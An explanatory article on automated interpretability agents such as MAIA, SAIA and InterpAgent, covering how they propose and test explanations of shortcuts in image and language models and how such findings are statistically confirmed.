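# Automated interpretability agents and the search for unknown model failures

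## Shortcuts nobody has listed, and the agents built to look for them

An interpretability agent is a language model with tools that studies another model. The language model that runs the agent is called the backbone model, and the model it studies is called the subject model. The agent designs inputs, runs them through the subject model, examines the outputs and proposes an explanation, in words, of what drives them. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced such agents in 2023, using them first on small artificial functions and then on image classifiers. Other researchers have since applied the idea to large language models. Explaining a model by hand takes experts a long time, and researchers hope agents will reduce that work and find faults nobody thought to check for. It is still unclear to what extent agents find such faults and to what extent they find familiar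 kinds.

### A bird detector and its beach

Suppose a company trains a model to detect birds in photographs, and most of its bird photographs come from the seaside. The data then contains a spurious correlation, which is a statistical link between the label (bird) and a feature the task is not about (sand). The correlation exists whether or not a model uses it. If the trained detector does use it, scoring a gull high on a beach and low in a car park, the beach has become a shortcut. A failure mode is a describable class of inputs on which a model errs or behaves in an unintended way, and this detector's failure mode is birds away from beaches.

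*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, draws the same distinction in symbols. The task determines which input features are relevant, a subset called F_relevant. A correlation c(f_i, f_j) between an input feature f_i and a target feature f_j is spurious when f_i lies outside that subset, however strong the correlation is. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. If the company wanted to sort the same images by habitat, the sand would be relevant and the plumage spurious. So nobody can identify a shortcut from the data and the model alone, without knowing what the model is for.

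Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout changed, because it had learned where the shapes were. The paper also describes a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on and surprisingly badly on X-rays from elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals.

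### What a fixed list leaves out

Many audits start from a list of features the model might be using. TCAV, a widely used method, tests concepts that the auditor supplies. For each concept, the auditor collects example images and trains a simple classifier to separate them from other images using the subject model's internal activations. This gives a direction inside the model that represents the concept, and the TCAV score measures how sensitive a class is to movement along that direction. An auditor of the bird detector might test wings, beaks, branches and sky. All four scores could be accurate without showing that sand needed a test too.

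*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) describes two other ways to look for shortcuts without a hand-written list, each with a different limitation. Auditors can search the training data for concepts that appear unusually often with one label, but this does not show which of those links the model learned. They can also study the model's mistakes on held-out images, but this works only if those images include counterexamples, such as inland birds.

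People can find shortcuts without a list if they are shown the right pictures. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) split the training images of each class in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, into the main patterns a classifier responded to. One person then looked through ten patterns per class and marked those that showed something other than the class object. The labelling took about 13 hours and, after a second person's check, produced 322 spurious features in 233 classes. One of these features is the bird feeder, which is visible in about 15 percent of the hummingbird training images. Four ImageNet models labelled pictures of a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird", including some with bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. People still had to recognise every spurious feature themselves, and the search covered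 only what a person can see at a glance.

### Knowing what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured how much detecting a shortcut depends on knowing in advance what to look for. They planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew the right answers. Their models sorted hand X-rays by bone age, knee X-rays by arthritis severity, and photographs of dogs by breed. In the training images of one class, they added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a background blur. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the same signal to images that lacked it and that the model had placed in another class. They counted the model as reliant on the signal if more than 85 percent of those images moved to the class trained with it. They counted a comparison model as normal if fewer than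 10 percent moved for every signal.

The team then tried three families of explanation: heat maps of the pixels that matter to a prediction, TCAV, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on the model's error for a given test image. They scored the heat maps with a similarity index on which two random images score near 0 and identical images score 1. When the bone-age images carried the tag, heat maps from the model that relied on it matched an ideal map, which marks only the tag, at 0.65 to 0.81 depending on the method. For the blur, the match was only 0.13 to 0.21, so the heat maps missed that shortcut even though the test images contained it. Heat maps also raised false alarms, since those from normal models, which ignored the tag, still matched the tag-only map at 0.46 to 0.61. TCAV was less prone to false alarms, and it detected the tag and the stripes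 when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it struggled with the blur even then. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, TCAV's scores did not distinguish a reliant model from a normal one.

To see what this means in practice, Adebayo and colleagues ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They assigned people at random to two groups, told one group explicitly about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. Participants saw the dog-breed model's predictions, with or without an explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend it for deployment. The medians were these:

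| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Reliant model, not told | Reliant model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who knew about the signals and had TCAV scores for them gave a rating that amounts to a rejection. Explanations had some effect on the uninformed group, whose median rating for the reliant model was 3 with them and 4 without. But 3 is the midpoint of the scale, and people with influence rankings also gave a good model a 3, so that rating is a weak audit result.

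Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) gave a partial reply within the year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. To test whether the explanations lack the information or people fail to read it, they replaced the person with a trained classifier. For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe, random noise), they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, using simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart using explanations from 70 of each, then tested it on the other 30 of each, where guessing would score 0.5. With heat maps, the classifier scored 0.72 to 0.83 on one dataset and at least 0.98 on the other. On the second dataset, it did as well with artefact-free images from unaffected classes, where a person would see nothing odd in the heat map.

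So the information is often there. Figures from Adebayo and colleagues support this. On bone-age images without the tag, three of the four kinds of heat map differed a good deal between reliant and normal models, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. The reply is only partial, because the classifier had to learn from 140 models, each labelled by whether it relied on the artefact in question. An auditor with one suspect model has no such collection. The classifier also outputs only yes or no, while someone repairing the bird detector needs to know that the shortcut is the beach.

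### From labels to experiments

Researchers were already describing in words what networks respond to, mostly one neuron at a time. Early methods matched each neuron to a fixed vocabulary of objects, parts and materials, and later to simple logical combinations of these. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) objects that such methods "cannot be used to surface novel or unexpected behaviors". It introduces MILAN, which starts from exemplars, the dataset inputs that produce the strongest response in a model or one of its parts. MILAN takes 15 exemplars per neuron and writes a free-text description of what they have in common, using a captioning model trained on some 60,000 human descriptions. It could identify a neuron that responds to splashes of water, which had no clear equivalent in the older vocabularies. But the descriptions are still limited by the exemplars.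 If all 15 show gulls on sand, no caption can establish whether the neuron responds to the gulls, the sand or the two together.

An agent can make the missing picture. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) let a language model choose its own inputs to an unknown function, observe the outputs and revise its description, whereas earlier systems had captioned examples that someone else had selected. The agent beat the one-pass methods but still failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) added tools that generate and edit images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) had the agent check its conclusion on fresh images before stopping. Unlike one-pass labelling, an agent can test its hypothesis.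 For example, it can request a counterfactual edit that puts the same gull in a car park and changes nothing else, then see whether the score drops.

The car-park test needs only black-box tools, which use a model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools read or change the activations inside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a language model that hides a gender bias. An agent can check whether the activations carry information about gender, then shift them along the direction that represents gender and see whether the answers change. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that studies single components of a language model and is instructed to propose two to five hypotheses after every new result. Another common white-box tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's activations into many features,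 each of which is active on few inputs and can often be named. Agents have begun to take over the naming. *AnyBottle* (2026) allows its agent 25 rounds of experiments on a feature before asking for a label, and *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) ties each proposed explanation to tests with numerical outcomes.

### Three grades of discovery

When an agent reports a shortcut, the report can mean quite different things depending on who knew what beforehand.

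In blind recovery, the most modest grade, the experimenters know the shortcut and the agent does not. Li and colleagues built a detector whose score for a bird falls when the picture shows no beach, and gave the agent the detector and the word "bird". This is a planted shortcut, a dependence that experimenters build in so that they know the right answer. Their benchmark has 130 such models with 18 types of reliance, which they took from weaknesses already known in vision models. Success on the benchmark is good evidence that an agent's experiments work, but weaker evidence that the agent can find unexpected shortcuts, because it can test only what it thinks of and the published weaknesses are an obvious place to start.

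A new instance of a known kind is a dependence that nobody had documented for this model but that belongs to a familiar type. Li and colleagues also ran their agent on models they had not altered. It reported that the image encoder of CLIP, a model that links pictures and text, recognises teachers by their classrooms, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. Methods without an agent can find such dependences too. Păduraru and colleagues compared a fine-tuned CLIP model's learned weights with the representations of many concepts, and "firemen" stood out for the class "fire truck". The model recognised all 1,000 generated pictures of a peafowl. With firemen in the picture, it got 5.3 percent right and labelled 93.4 percent "fire truck". Such finds are useful even though the type is familiar, because an auditor with "background and nearby objects" on the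 list may never think to test pictures of a peafowl with firemen.

A new kind of shortcut is a dependence on a type of attribute that earlier lists did not contain. The clearest example is historical and did not involve agents. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that exploit high-frequency patterns almost invisible to the human eye. Neither a list of backgrounds, textures and hospital tags nor inspecting the photographs would have led anyone to these patterns. Whether a shortcut counts as a new kind also depends on when it is found. These patterns are now in the literature, so the next model caught using them is a new instance of a known kind.

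Papers seldom say which of these grades they claim. Li and colleagues call the classroom and crosswalk dependences "previously unreported", which is accurate in the narrow sense that nobody had published this dependence for this model. That description covers both a new kind of shortcut and one more background effect in a model nobody had checked for it. To tell the two apart, a reader has to compare the finding with a list of types that existed beforehand. The 18 types in the same paper's benchmark can serve as that list, and they already include reliance on background and on context.

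## How an agent proposes, tests and revises an explanation

An agent can report a new kind of shortcut only if the idea comes up during its run, either from the backbone model or from the result of an experiment. How often experiments can suggest new ideas depends on the agent's design. Two systems illustrate this. Rott Shaham and colleagues published MAIA in 2024, and Li and colleagues presented SAIA, a self-reflective agent developed from MAIA, in 2025.

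### MAIA, the 2024 starting point

MAIA stands for Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent. Its backbone was GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepted both images and text and has long been overtaken by newer models. Rott Shaham and colleagues did not train GPT-4V for this work but gave it a prompt containing the documentation for a small library of Python functions and a task, such as describing one unit of CLIP or finding the contexts in which a classifier fails to recognise labradors. GPT-4V answered with a short Python program. Ordinary software ran the program and returned numbers and images, which GPT-4V used to write the next program. This repeated until GPT-4V wrote a final description and a short label instead of more code.

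The library has two classes, System and Tools. System gives the agent access to the subject model. To study one neuron, the agent names the model, the layer and the unit number. It can then submit a list of images and get back the neuron's activation on each, which measures how strongly the neuron responded. It also gets a copy of each image with everything darkened except the region that produced the response. To study a whole classifier, the researchers connect System to the output for one class, and the same kind of call returns that class's probability. The only other change needed is to the wording of the task.

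Tools contains the functions that MAIA uses to run experiments. One function runs ImageNet's validation images through the subject and returns the 15 exemplars with the highest activations. MAIA often began with this function. Another sends the agent's own prompts to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, so that the agent can test scenes no dataset contains. InstructPix2Pix makes counterfactual edits by altering an image according to a written instruction. The documentation includes an instruction to phrase each edit as a replacement, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie, because InstructPix2Pix was unreliable at removing things.

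In one sample experiment from the documentation, the agent generates an image of a fox and a rabbit watching a film under a starry sky. It then replaces the rabbit with a bear, and in a third image keeps the rabbit but replaces the night with a sunrise. Each new prompt changes one element of the original, so a drop in activation suggests that the replaced element, the rabbit or the night, contributed to it.

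Two more functions address the risk that earlier tests will bias how an agent interprets images. After several rounds of testing "sand", for example, GPT-4V might describe any pale surface as sand. The agent can use these functions to send its images to a new instance of GPT-4V without the history of earlier experiments. One function returns a description of the highlighted region in each image, and the other returns a summary of what a set of images has in common. Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that MAIA used these functions when earlier hypotheses had failed or when the images were complicated.

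The last function logs the results the agent chooses to record, and later experiments can draw only on those results. If the agent has already looked at exemplars and its own images produce activations below a threshold taken from those exemplars, the function adds an instruction to keep experimenting.

Suppose the bird detector's exemplars show gulls and terns on sand. The agent might propose that the detector responds to seabirds, white birds, sand or open sky. It then writes a program that generates pictures of a gull on a beach, a gull in a car park, a robin on a beach and an empty beach, and records the detector's score for each. If the gull scores lower in the car park and the robin scores high on the beach, the seabird and white-bird explanations look weak. The agent can then replace the sand with grass in one beach picture, leaving the sky unchanged, to test whether the sand or the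 sky matters.

Researchers still use this design. *AnyBottle* keeps MAIA's main functions. It gives the agent the exemplars at the start and recommends small experiments of one to three prompts or edits at a time. It runs on local vision-language models. In early 2025, Rott Shaham and colleagues had found that freely available backbone models performed much worse than GPT-4V.

### How good MAIA's descriptions were

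Nobody has a verified description of a real neuron to check an explanation against, so Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons from image-recognition software. Each responds to concepts that the researchers specified in words and took from human descriptions of real neurons. Some respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, or to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

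Crowd workers then saw the true concept and two descriptions, and picked the description that matched the concept better. They preferred MAIA's description to that of MILAN, an earlier system that only captions exemplars, 73% of the time, and to a human expert's 53% of the time. The experts were eight interpretability researchers who wrote their own programs with MAIA's functions. They usually took about seven steps per neuron, and once took 39.

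A preference of 0.53 means that MAIA and the experts were about level. A third comparison slightly favours the experts: crowd workers preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's at a rate of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for MAIA's descriptions over MILAN's. But the experts labelled only a quarter of the neurons, so the two rates cover different sets of neurons.

For real neurons, the team measured how well a description predicts activations on new images. They sampled 100 neurons from each of three vision models. Each neuron had three descriptions, from MAIA, MILAN and the experts. For each description, one instance of GPT-4 wrote seven prompts that should activate the neuron if the description was accurate, and seven unrelated ones. Another instance then chose, from all 42 prompts, the seven that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it least. An image generator made images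 from the prompts, and the team recorded the neuron's activations.

Pooling the prompts makes the test harder for an incomplete label to pass. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and dogs, but one method labels it only "trains". If another method added dog prompts to the pool, GPT-4 may pick them as a poor fit for "trains", and they will then produce strong activations where the label implies weak ones. If no method added dog prompts, the test can still rank the proposed labels, but it can't reveal that they all missed dogs.

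In ResNet-152, a widely used image classifier, the pictures that fitted MAIA's labels produced an average activation of 3.50, against 2.99 for MILAN and 4.15 for the experts. In CLIP's image encoder, the averages were 3.41, 2.79 and 3.29. Nearly all of MAIA's advantage over MILAN in ResNet-152 came from the last group of layers, where it scored 7.10 against 5.41. In the group before that, MAIA and MILAN both scored 1.28, so MAIA's experiments did not improve on a plain caption there. The experts, who had the same functions but worked on only a quarter of the units, scored 2.59.

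MAIA has a stronger model than MILAN and can also run experiments. To see how much the experiments contribute, Rott Shaham and colleagues kept MAIA's backbone model and removed some of its functions. They tested one version without image generation and another without exemplars. Both still worked to some extent, but they were less accurate on average than the full agent, which did best when it began with exemplars and then tested its ideas on generated images. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a better image generator, also raised accuracy, so poor image quality had been limiting the agent's performance.

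The ablation suggests that good hypotheses often come from real data and that experiments then refine them. An agent without exemplars must first happen to generate an image that the neuron responds to, and until then its results give it little guidance. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers scored final labels and did not trace where each hypothesis came from. The version without exemplars also did fairly well, so GPT-4V's own guesses must have helped.

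Starting from real data also has a limit, since MAIA's exemplars come from ImageNet and cannot reveal a cue that ImageNet does not contain.

### SAIA: a check before stopping

MAIA sometimes stopped too early. In one run it generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more strongly than the exemplars had. It then gave a label that fitted that one picture, without testing anything more general. Rott Shaham and colleagues called this confirmation bias and concluded that the agent still needed human supervision. The log's instruction to run more experiments would not have helped, since it applies only when activations are low.

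In SAIA, the Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent, Li and colleagues added a test that a conclusion must pass before a run can end early. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the backbone and kept MAIA's functions with some practical changes, such as letting a program reuse variables from an earlier one. The subject model scores an image for a named concept, such as "vase" or "pedestrian", and SAIA looks for attributes that raise or lower that score while the object stays in the picture.

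A run begins with the hypothesis-testing stage, which resembles MAIA's loop. SAIA writes a program, analyses the resulting images and scores, and updates a numbered list of hypotheses. It is instructed to summarise what the high-scoring images have in common without being influenced by earlier hypotheses, to test every hypothesis, and to conclude only when several experiments agree. When the image generator doesn't follow a prompt, SAIA usually works around the problem, for instance by editing an exemplar.

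The self-reflection stage starts once SAIA has reached a conclusion. Another model instance reads the conclusion and writes ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. All twenty images include the object. If SAIA has concluded that a bird detector scores birds higher on beaches, ten prompts put birds on beaches and ten put them elsewhere, while species, weather and camera angle vary. An image generator makes the images and the subject model scores them.

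SAIA's software then compares the average scores of the two groups. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the run ends and SAIA returns its conclusion. Li and colleagues say the threshold was "empirically set" but don't give its value, so another team could not reproduce the exact stopping rule.

If the gap is too small, SAIA receives all twenty pictures with their prompts and scores, and the ten real images that scored highest. The instructions present SAIA's own conclusion as a proposal from "a fellow scientist", which may make it easier to drop. SAIA's task is to group all the high-scoring images, whichever set they came from, and look for what they share. It then writes a new list of hypotheses and returns to testing.

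A round is one pass through both stages. Li and colleagues capped runs at 10 rounds, but most stopped after 2 to 4. If no conclusion passes by the tenth round, SAIA returns the one that best matched the subject's behaviour, which is usually the latest. A 10-round run cost about $3, and each round took 10 to 20 minutes.

The check doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance, so SAIA can use it on models whose shortcuts are unknown. But the check may not be fully independent of SAIA's backbone model. The paper's main text names Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model that writes the test prompts, while the appendix names GPT-4o. If the model writing the prompts is another copy of the backbone, it shares the backbone's associations and may leave out the same counterexamples.

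### Scoring an explanation

To compare SAIA with other methods, Li and colleagues used the predictiveness score. It is the share of new test images whose high or low response an explanation predicts correctly. The test set again has ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. For image i, let p_i be the predicted response and m_i the measured one. Each is either "high" or "low", and a cut-off on the subject model's score decides m_i. With N images in total:

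predictiveness = (number of images for which p_i = m_i) / N

Suppose the explanation is "prefers beaches". If 9 of the 10 beach pictures score high and 7 of the 10 inland pictures score low, the predictiveness is (9 + 7) / 20 = 0.8. If the detector recognises every bird equally well, all 20 pictures score high, so only the 10 beach predictions are right and the predictiveness is 0.5. A worthless explanation therefore scores 0.5 on average, and small differences mean little with only 20 images.

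Even a perfect description can score below 1, because image generators make mistakes and a dependence may be weak. Li and colleagues therefore scored the true description of each planted dependence and treated the result as the ceiling. SAIA's average score rose towards this ceiling over successive rounds.

The stopping test and the predictiveness score use the same kind of images. The stopping test compares the averages of two groups, so a few extreme images can create a large difference between them. The predictiveness score counts each image once, so extreme images get no extra weight. Both can mislead if the two groups differ in some way besides the attribute in the explanation.

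### The teddy bear in the classroom

Li and colleagues illustrate a revision with a model that detects teddy bears. After its first stage, SAIA concluded that the model relied on educational settings. The second model instance wrote some prompts that put teddy bears in such settings and others that put them elsewhere, and the subject model scored the resulting pictures.

Contrary to SAIA's prediction, the highest scores went to pictures in which a child was interacting directly with the bear, and an educational setting alone was not enough. SAIA's first conclusion was understandable, because classrooms and nurseries often contain children, and telling the two preferences apart requires pictures that have one without the other. SAIA narrowed its explanation from "educational settings" to "child interaction" and started a new round to test it.

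One of the paper's planted models is a teddy bear detector that responds more strongly when the person with the bear is young. If the example comes from that detector, SAIA's revised explanation is closer to the truth but not exact, because "interaction" describes what the child does, while the planted attribute is the person's age. More rounds could settle which of the two matters, for example by testing a child who ignores a nearby bear or an adult who hugs one.

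The revision depended on details that the prompts did not control. The prompt writer was supposed to hold the setting fixed within each group and let everything else vary, including whether a child held the bear. If every classroom picture had contained a child with a bear and no other picture had, the explanation "educational settings" would have passed the test.

### Three sources of a hypothesis

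MAIA and SAIA can draw hypotheses about the subject model from the backbone's general knowledge, patterns in the exemplars, and mismatches between a failed prediction and the observed result. These sources differ in how much they can help an agent look beyond familiar shortcuts.

An agent can propose an explanation from general knowledge, without any evidence from the subject model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can propose that a bird detector relies on beaches before it has seen any scores, because birds on beaches are common and reliance on background is a well-known fault. SAIA's prompt also includes suggestions. It lists four categories of bias: contextual, demographic, technical (such as lighting or camera angle) and spurious. It also gives two sample answers, a dog classifier that prefers white dogs and a surfboard classifier that prefers beaches. Li and colleagues planted dependences on white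 objects and beach settings in their test models, though the white objects were not dogs, and the beach settings were paired with birds, cars, dogs, horses and benches rather than surfboards. An agent that finds one of these dependences has run a real experiment, but the prompt had already suggested the attribute.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the backbone's assumptions may narrow the range of hypotheses. They suspect this is why SAIA did worse on detectors that reverse a stereotype, such as one that responds more strongly to an apron on a man.

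Exemplars come from the subject model's responses, so they can suggest explanations the backbone would not have guessed. If 12 of the 15 top-scoring birds have a fence behind them, the agent can test fences, even if no one had listed them as a possibility. But exemplars are more useful for producing candidate explanations than for choosing between them, as the example of gulls on sand showed.

A mismatch appears only after the agent has made a prediction. If a picture of a teddy bear in a classroom scores low when the explanation predicted a high score, the agent can compare it with the pictures that scored high. The comparison may reveal an attribute that was in neither the first hypothesis nor the exemplars. Of the three sources, this one depends least on prior expectations. However, the attribute must vary by chance in the test pictures, and the backbone must be able to detect and describe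 it. The faint high-frequency patterns that some classifiers rely on would probably meet neither condition.

In practice the sources mix, and a reader can't tell from a finished explanation where it came from. Li and colleagues measured how varied SAIA's hypotheses were by computing the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of hypotheses for each planted model. The average was 0.073, compared with 0.094 among the true descriptions of all 130 planted models, which cover many different objects. SAIA therefore considers a wide range of explanations for a single planted model. But a backbone can produce a varied list from general knowledge alone, so the measurement doesn't show which ideas came from results and which were there at the start.

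### The same loop inside a language model

In 2026, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* applied the loop to text and to features inside a language model. Its system, InterpAgent, mainly studies sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. One agent, FeatureFinder, searches for features worth explaining, and another, FeatureExplainer, explains them.

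FeatureFinder starts from prompts that the user has sorted into groups, for instance by language. It measures every feature on every prompt and keeps the features that are clearly more active in one group than in the rest. FeatureExplainer takes a feature and a first description, then writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. It runs them through the model and scores the description on seven measures. Some are based on the activations, and others on a language model's judgment of whether the description fits. The agent uses the lowest scores to revise the description, then tests it again. If two quite different descriptions score about equally well, it reports both and flags the feature as having more than one meaning.

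One feature had an automatic label about "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting. The agent revised this to informal French phrasing in such discussions. The paper measures the gap in activation between predicted and control prompts in units of the typical spread. The gap was 0 for the original label and 2.53 for the best revision. Another revision with almost the same wording scored −0.72, meaning its controls activated the feature more than its predicted prompts did. That difference must come largely from the prompts, so one batch of 24 is an unreliable basis for choosing between descriptions.

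The paper's main comparison is weaker than it looks because each original label was ranked against four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80 percent of the time by chance. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4 Sonnet as the backbone, a revision ranked first for about 80 percent of features, which the paper presents as an improvement over one-shot labels. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, the original label ranked first for 37 percent of features, nearly twice the 20 percent expected by chance. The French example shows that revision can repair a label, but these results do not show that it usually does.

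The way InterpAgent selects features matters more for finding unknown faults. FeatureFinder needs groups that the user has already labelled, so it looks for differences the user thought to ask about. FeatureExplainer's instructions then require it to abandon any feature that seems unrelated to the topics under study, before it forms a hypothesis. In a test on a small model of Python code, FeatureFinder recovered two of the four neurons that researchers had earlier identified by hand as helping the model close quotation marks. It missed one of the others because that neuron responds to both single and double quotation marks, which the user had put in separate groups.

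## How a proposed shortcut is confirmed or rejected

An agent's final explanation is only a hypothesis. If an agent reports that a bird detector relies on beaches, the pattern may be a coincidence in a small set of images, or the beach pictures may have differed from the others in some way besides the beach. Even if the report is correct, the reliance on beaches may not matter, for instance if the detector's owner only uses it on the shore.

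### Three claims in one

Confirming that an attribute is a shortcut requires separate evidence for three claims: the attribute correlates with the label in the data, the model's output changes when the attribute changes, and that change is unwanted.

A correlation in the data can be strong even if the model does not use it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for shortcuts in BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that they had trained to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Some pairs in the training data have "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence and "never", "none" or "no" in the second. For these pairs, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high as for the rest, but the researchers could not show that either model used the pattern.

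A model's output can also change with an attribute when nobody has established a correlation in its training data. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked seven large language models to decide on job, loan and university applications. They changed one attribute at a time and compared the decisions, without using correct answers or examining the models' training data. This method can show that a model responds to the formality of an application, but not that it learned to do so from a correlation.

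Whether a dependence is unwanted depends on what the model is for, as with the bird photographs sorted by habitat, so no experiment on the model can settle it. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leave that judgement to the user. Li and colleagues also leave it to the user to judge SAIA's findings. The judgement can be difficult. Ravuru and Srivastava, who also studied a classifier of toxic comments, list derogatory words such as "idiot" among its spurious features. Removing those words lowered the predicted toxicity more than removing any other feature on the list. But an insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so some auditors would call this dependence correct.

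### Lucky guesses

SAIA's predictiveness score rests on 20 test images. Suppose an explanation has nothing to do with the subject model, so that each of its 20 predictions has a one-half chance of being right. The probability of 15 or more correct predictions is

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2^20 = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

For a single explanation chosen in advance, 15 out of 20 is therefore reasonable evidence. But agents try many explanations, and if an agent tests ten independent wrong ones, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.021)^10, or about 0.19.

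These figures are illustrative and do not estimate any agent's error rate. SAIA's hypotheses build on one another, so they are not independent, and its stopping test compares average scores instead of counting correct predictions. Still, SAIA gets up to ten attempts to pass that test. One method that Li and colleagues compare with SAIA runs ten separate agents and keeps the explanation with the highest predictiveness score, which favours lucky explanations.

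Fresh test inputs largely remove this problem. The agent first chooses its best explanation, then someone generates 20 new images and tests that explanation on them once. A wrong explanation that passed by luck has a 0.021 chance of passing again, so the probability that any of the ten passes both tests is about 0.004. The images are no longer fresh if the agent sees a failed result, revises its explanation and tries again on them, because they have then influenced its choice.

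### Faults in the tools

Generating new images does not help if every batch has the same flaw. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA's image editor had trouble with changes defined relative to other objects in a picture, and with unusual changes such as replacing a person with a vase. The image generator had difficulty attaching attributes to the right part of a scene. These errors sometimes led MAIA to a wrong prediction. If an agent asks for a gull in a car park and gets a gull on a beach with a car behind it, a high score will look like evidence that the model being tested does not depend on the beach. Faulty images can hide a real dependence in this way, and they can also suggest a false one. The researchers warn that a problem may exist even if MAIA finds no evidence of it.

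In one test of how SAIA handles bad images, Li and colleagues replaced half of its image prompts with an empty string, so the generator drew something unrelated. SAIA detected the problem in 80 percent of the corrupted trials and either changed its approach or ignored the images. It missed the problem in the other 20 percent, although an unrelated image is one of the easier errors to spot.

The other experiment used a tie detector that relies on the wearer being a man. The researchers changed "a person" in SAIA's prompts to "a man" in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of cases, and to "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the dependence at every setting but needed more rounds when the generator favoured men, because pictures of women, which would have scored low, were then rare. The unaltered generator also almost always draws a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". SAIA's success is only partly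 reassuring, because the researchers altered only the phrase "a person" and SAIA could still test gender by asking for a woman explicitly. It might never test a less familiar attribute, and would then miss the generator's bias.

The model that writes the test can cause a similar problem if it shares associations with the model that drew the conclusion. For example, if both associate offices with men in ties, the test may wrongly confirm that the tie detector responds more strongly to offices. Using a different family of models to write the test reduces this risk. Testing on real photographs, as Li and colleagues did for some findings, avoids the image generator's quirks, but those photographs contain their own correlations.

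### Paired applications

Arcuschin and colleagues built a stricter procedure for yes-or-no decisions. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes attributes that might matter. It has no access to the subject model's decisions, so it cannot fit its proposals to chance patterns in them. Another model then writes two versions of each test application, one with the attribute and one either without it or with its opposite.

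Because such edits often change several things at once, a judge model rates up to 100 pairs per attribute from 1 to 5 on how well they isolate that attribute. An attribute goes forward only if at least 75 percent of its pairs score 4 or 5. This filter removed 235 of 556 candidates, or 42 percent. It removed 65 percent in hiring, compared with 20 percent for loans and 27 percent for university admissions, because CVs are hard to edit without changing something else. To make a CV longer or shorter, the generator added or deleted achievements. When it replaced a community college with Harvard, it often also turned an associate degree into a bachelor's degree. To suggest an older applicant, it added jobs from twenty years earlier, which also gave the applicant more experience.

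The study therefore provides no evidence on whether the models prefer long CVs or older applicants, though many auditors would want to test length and age first. The judge is also imperfect. One of the researchers independently rated 75 pairs, and 80 percent of those ratings were within one point of the judge's. But the pass mark lies between 3 and 4, so a one-point difference can decide whether a pair counts as clean.

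The researchers also discard attributes that the subject model cites as a reason in more than 30 percent of the relevant responses, because they are looking for influences that models leave unmentioned. To the rest they apply McNemar's test, which suits yes-or-no answers to paired inputs. Suppose a model decides on 200 loan applications, each written once in formal and once in casual English:

| | Casual version approved | Casual version rejected |
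|---|---|---|
| Formal version approved | 120 | 16 |
| Formal version rejected | 4 | 60 |

In 180 pairs, both versions get the same decision, so these pairs do not favour either tone. In the other 20, called discordant pairs, the model approves only the formal version 16 times and only the other version 4 times. If tone had no effect, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either version. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4, in either direction, would then be 2 × 6,196 / 1,048,576, or about 0.012. The effect size is (16 − 4) / 200 = 0.06, so the model approves formal applications 6 percentage points more often.

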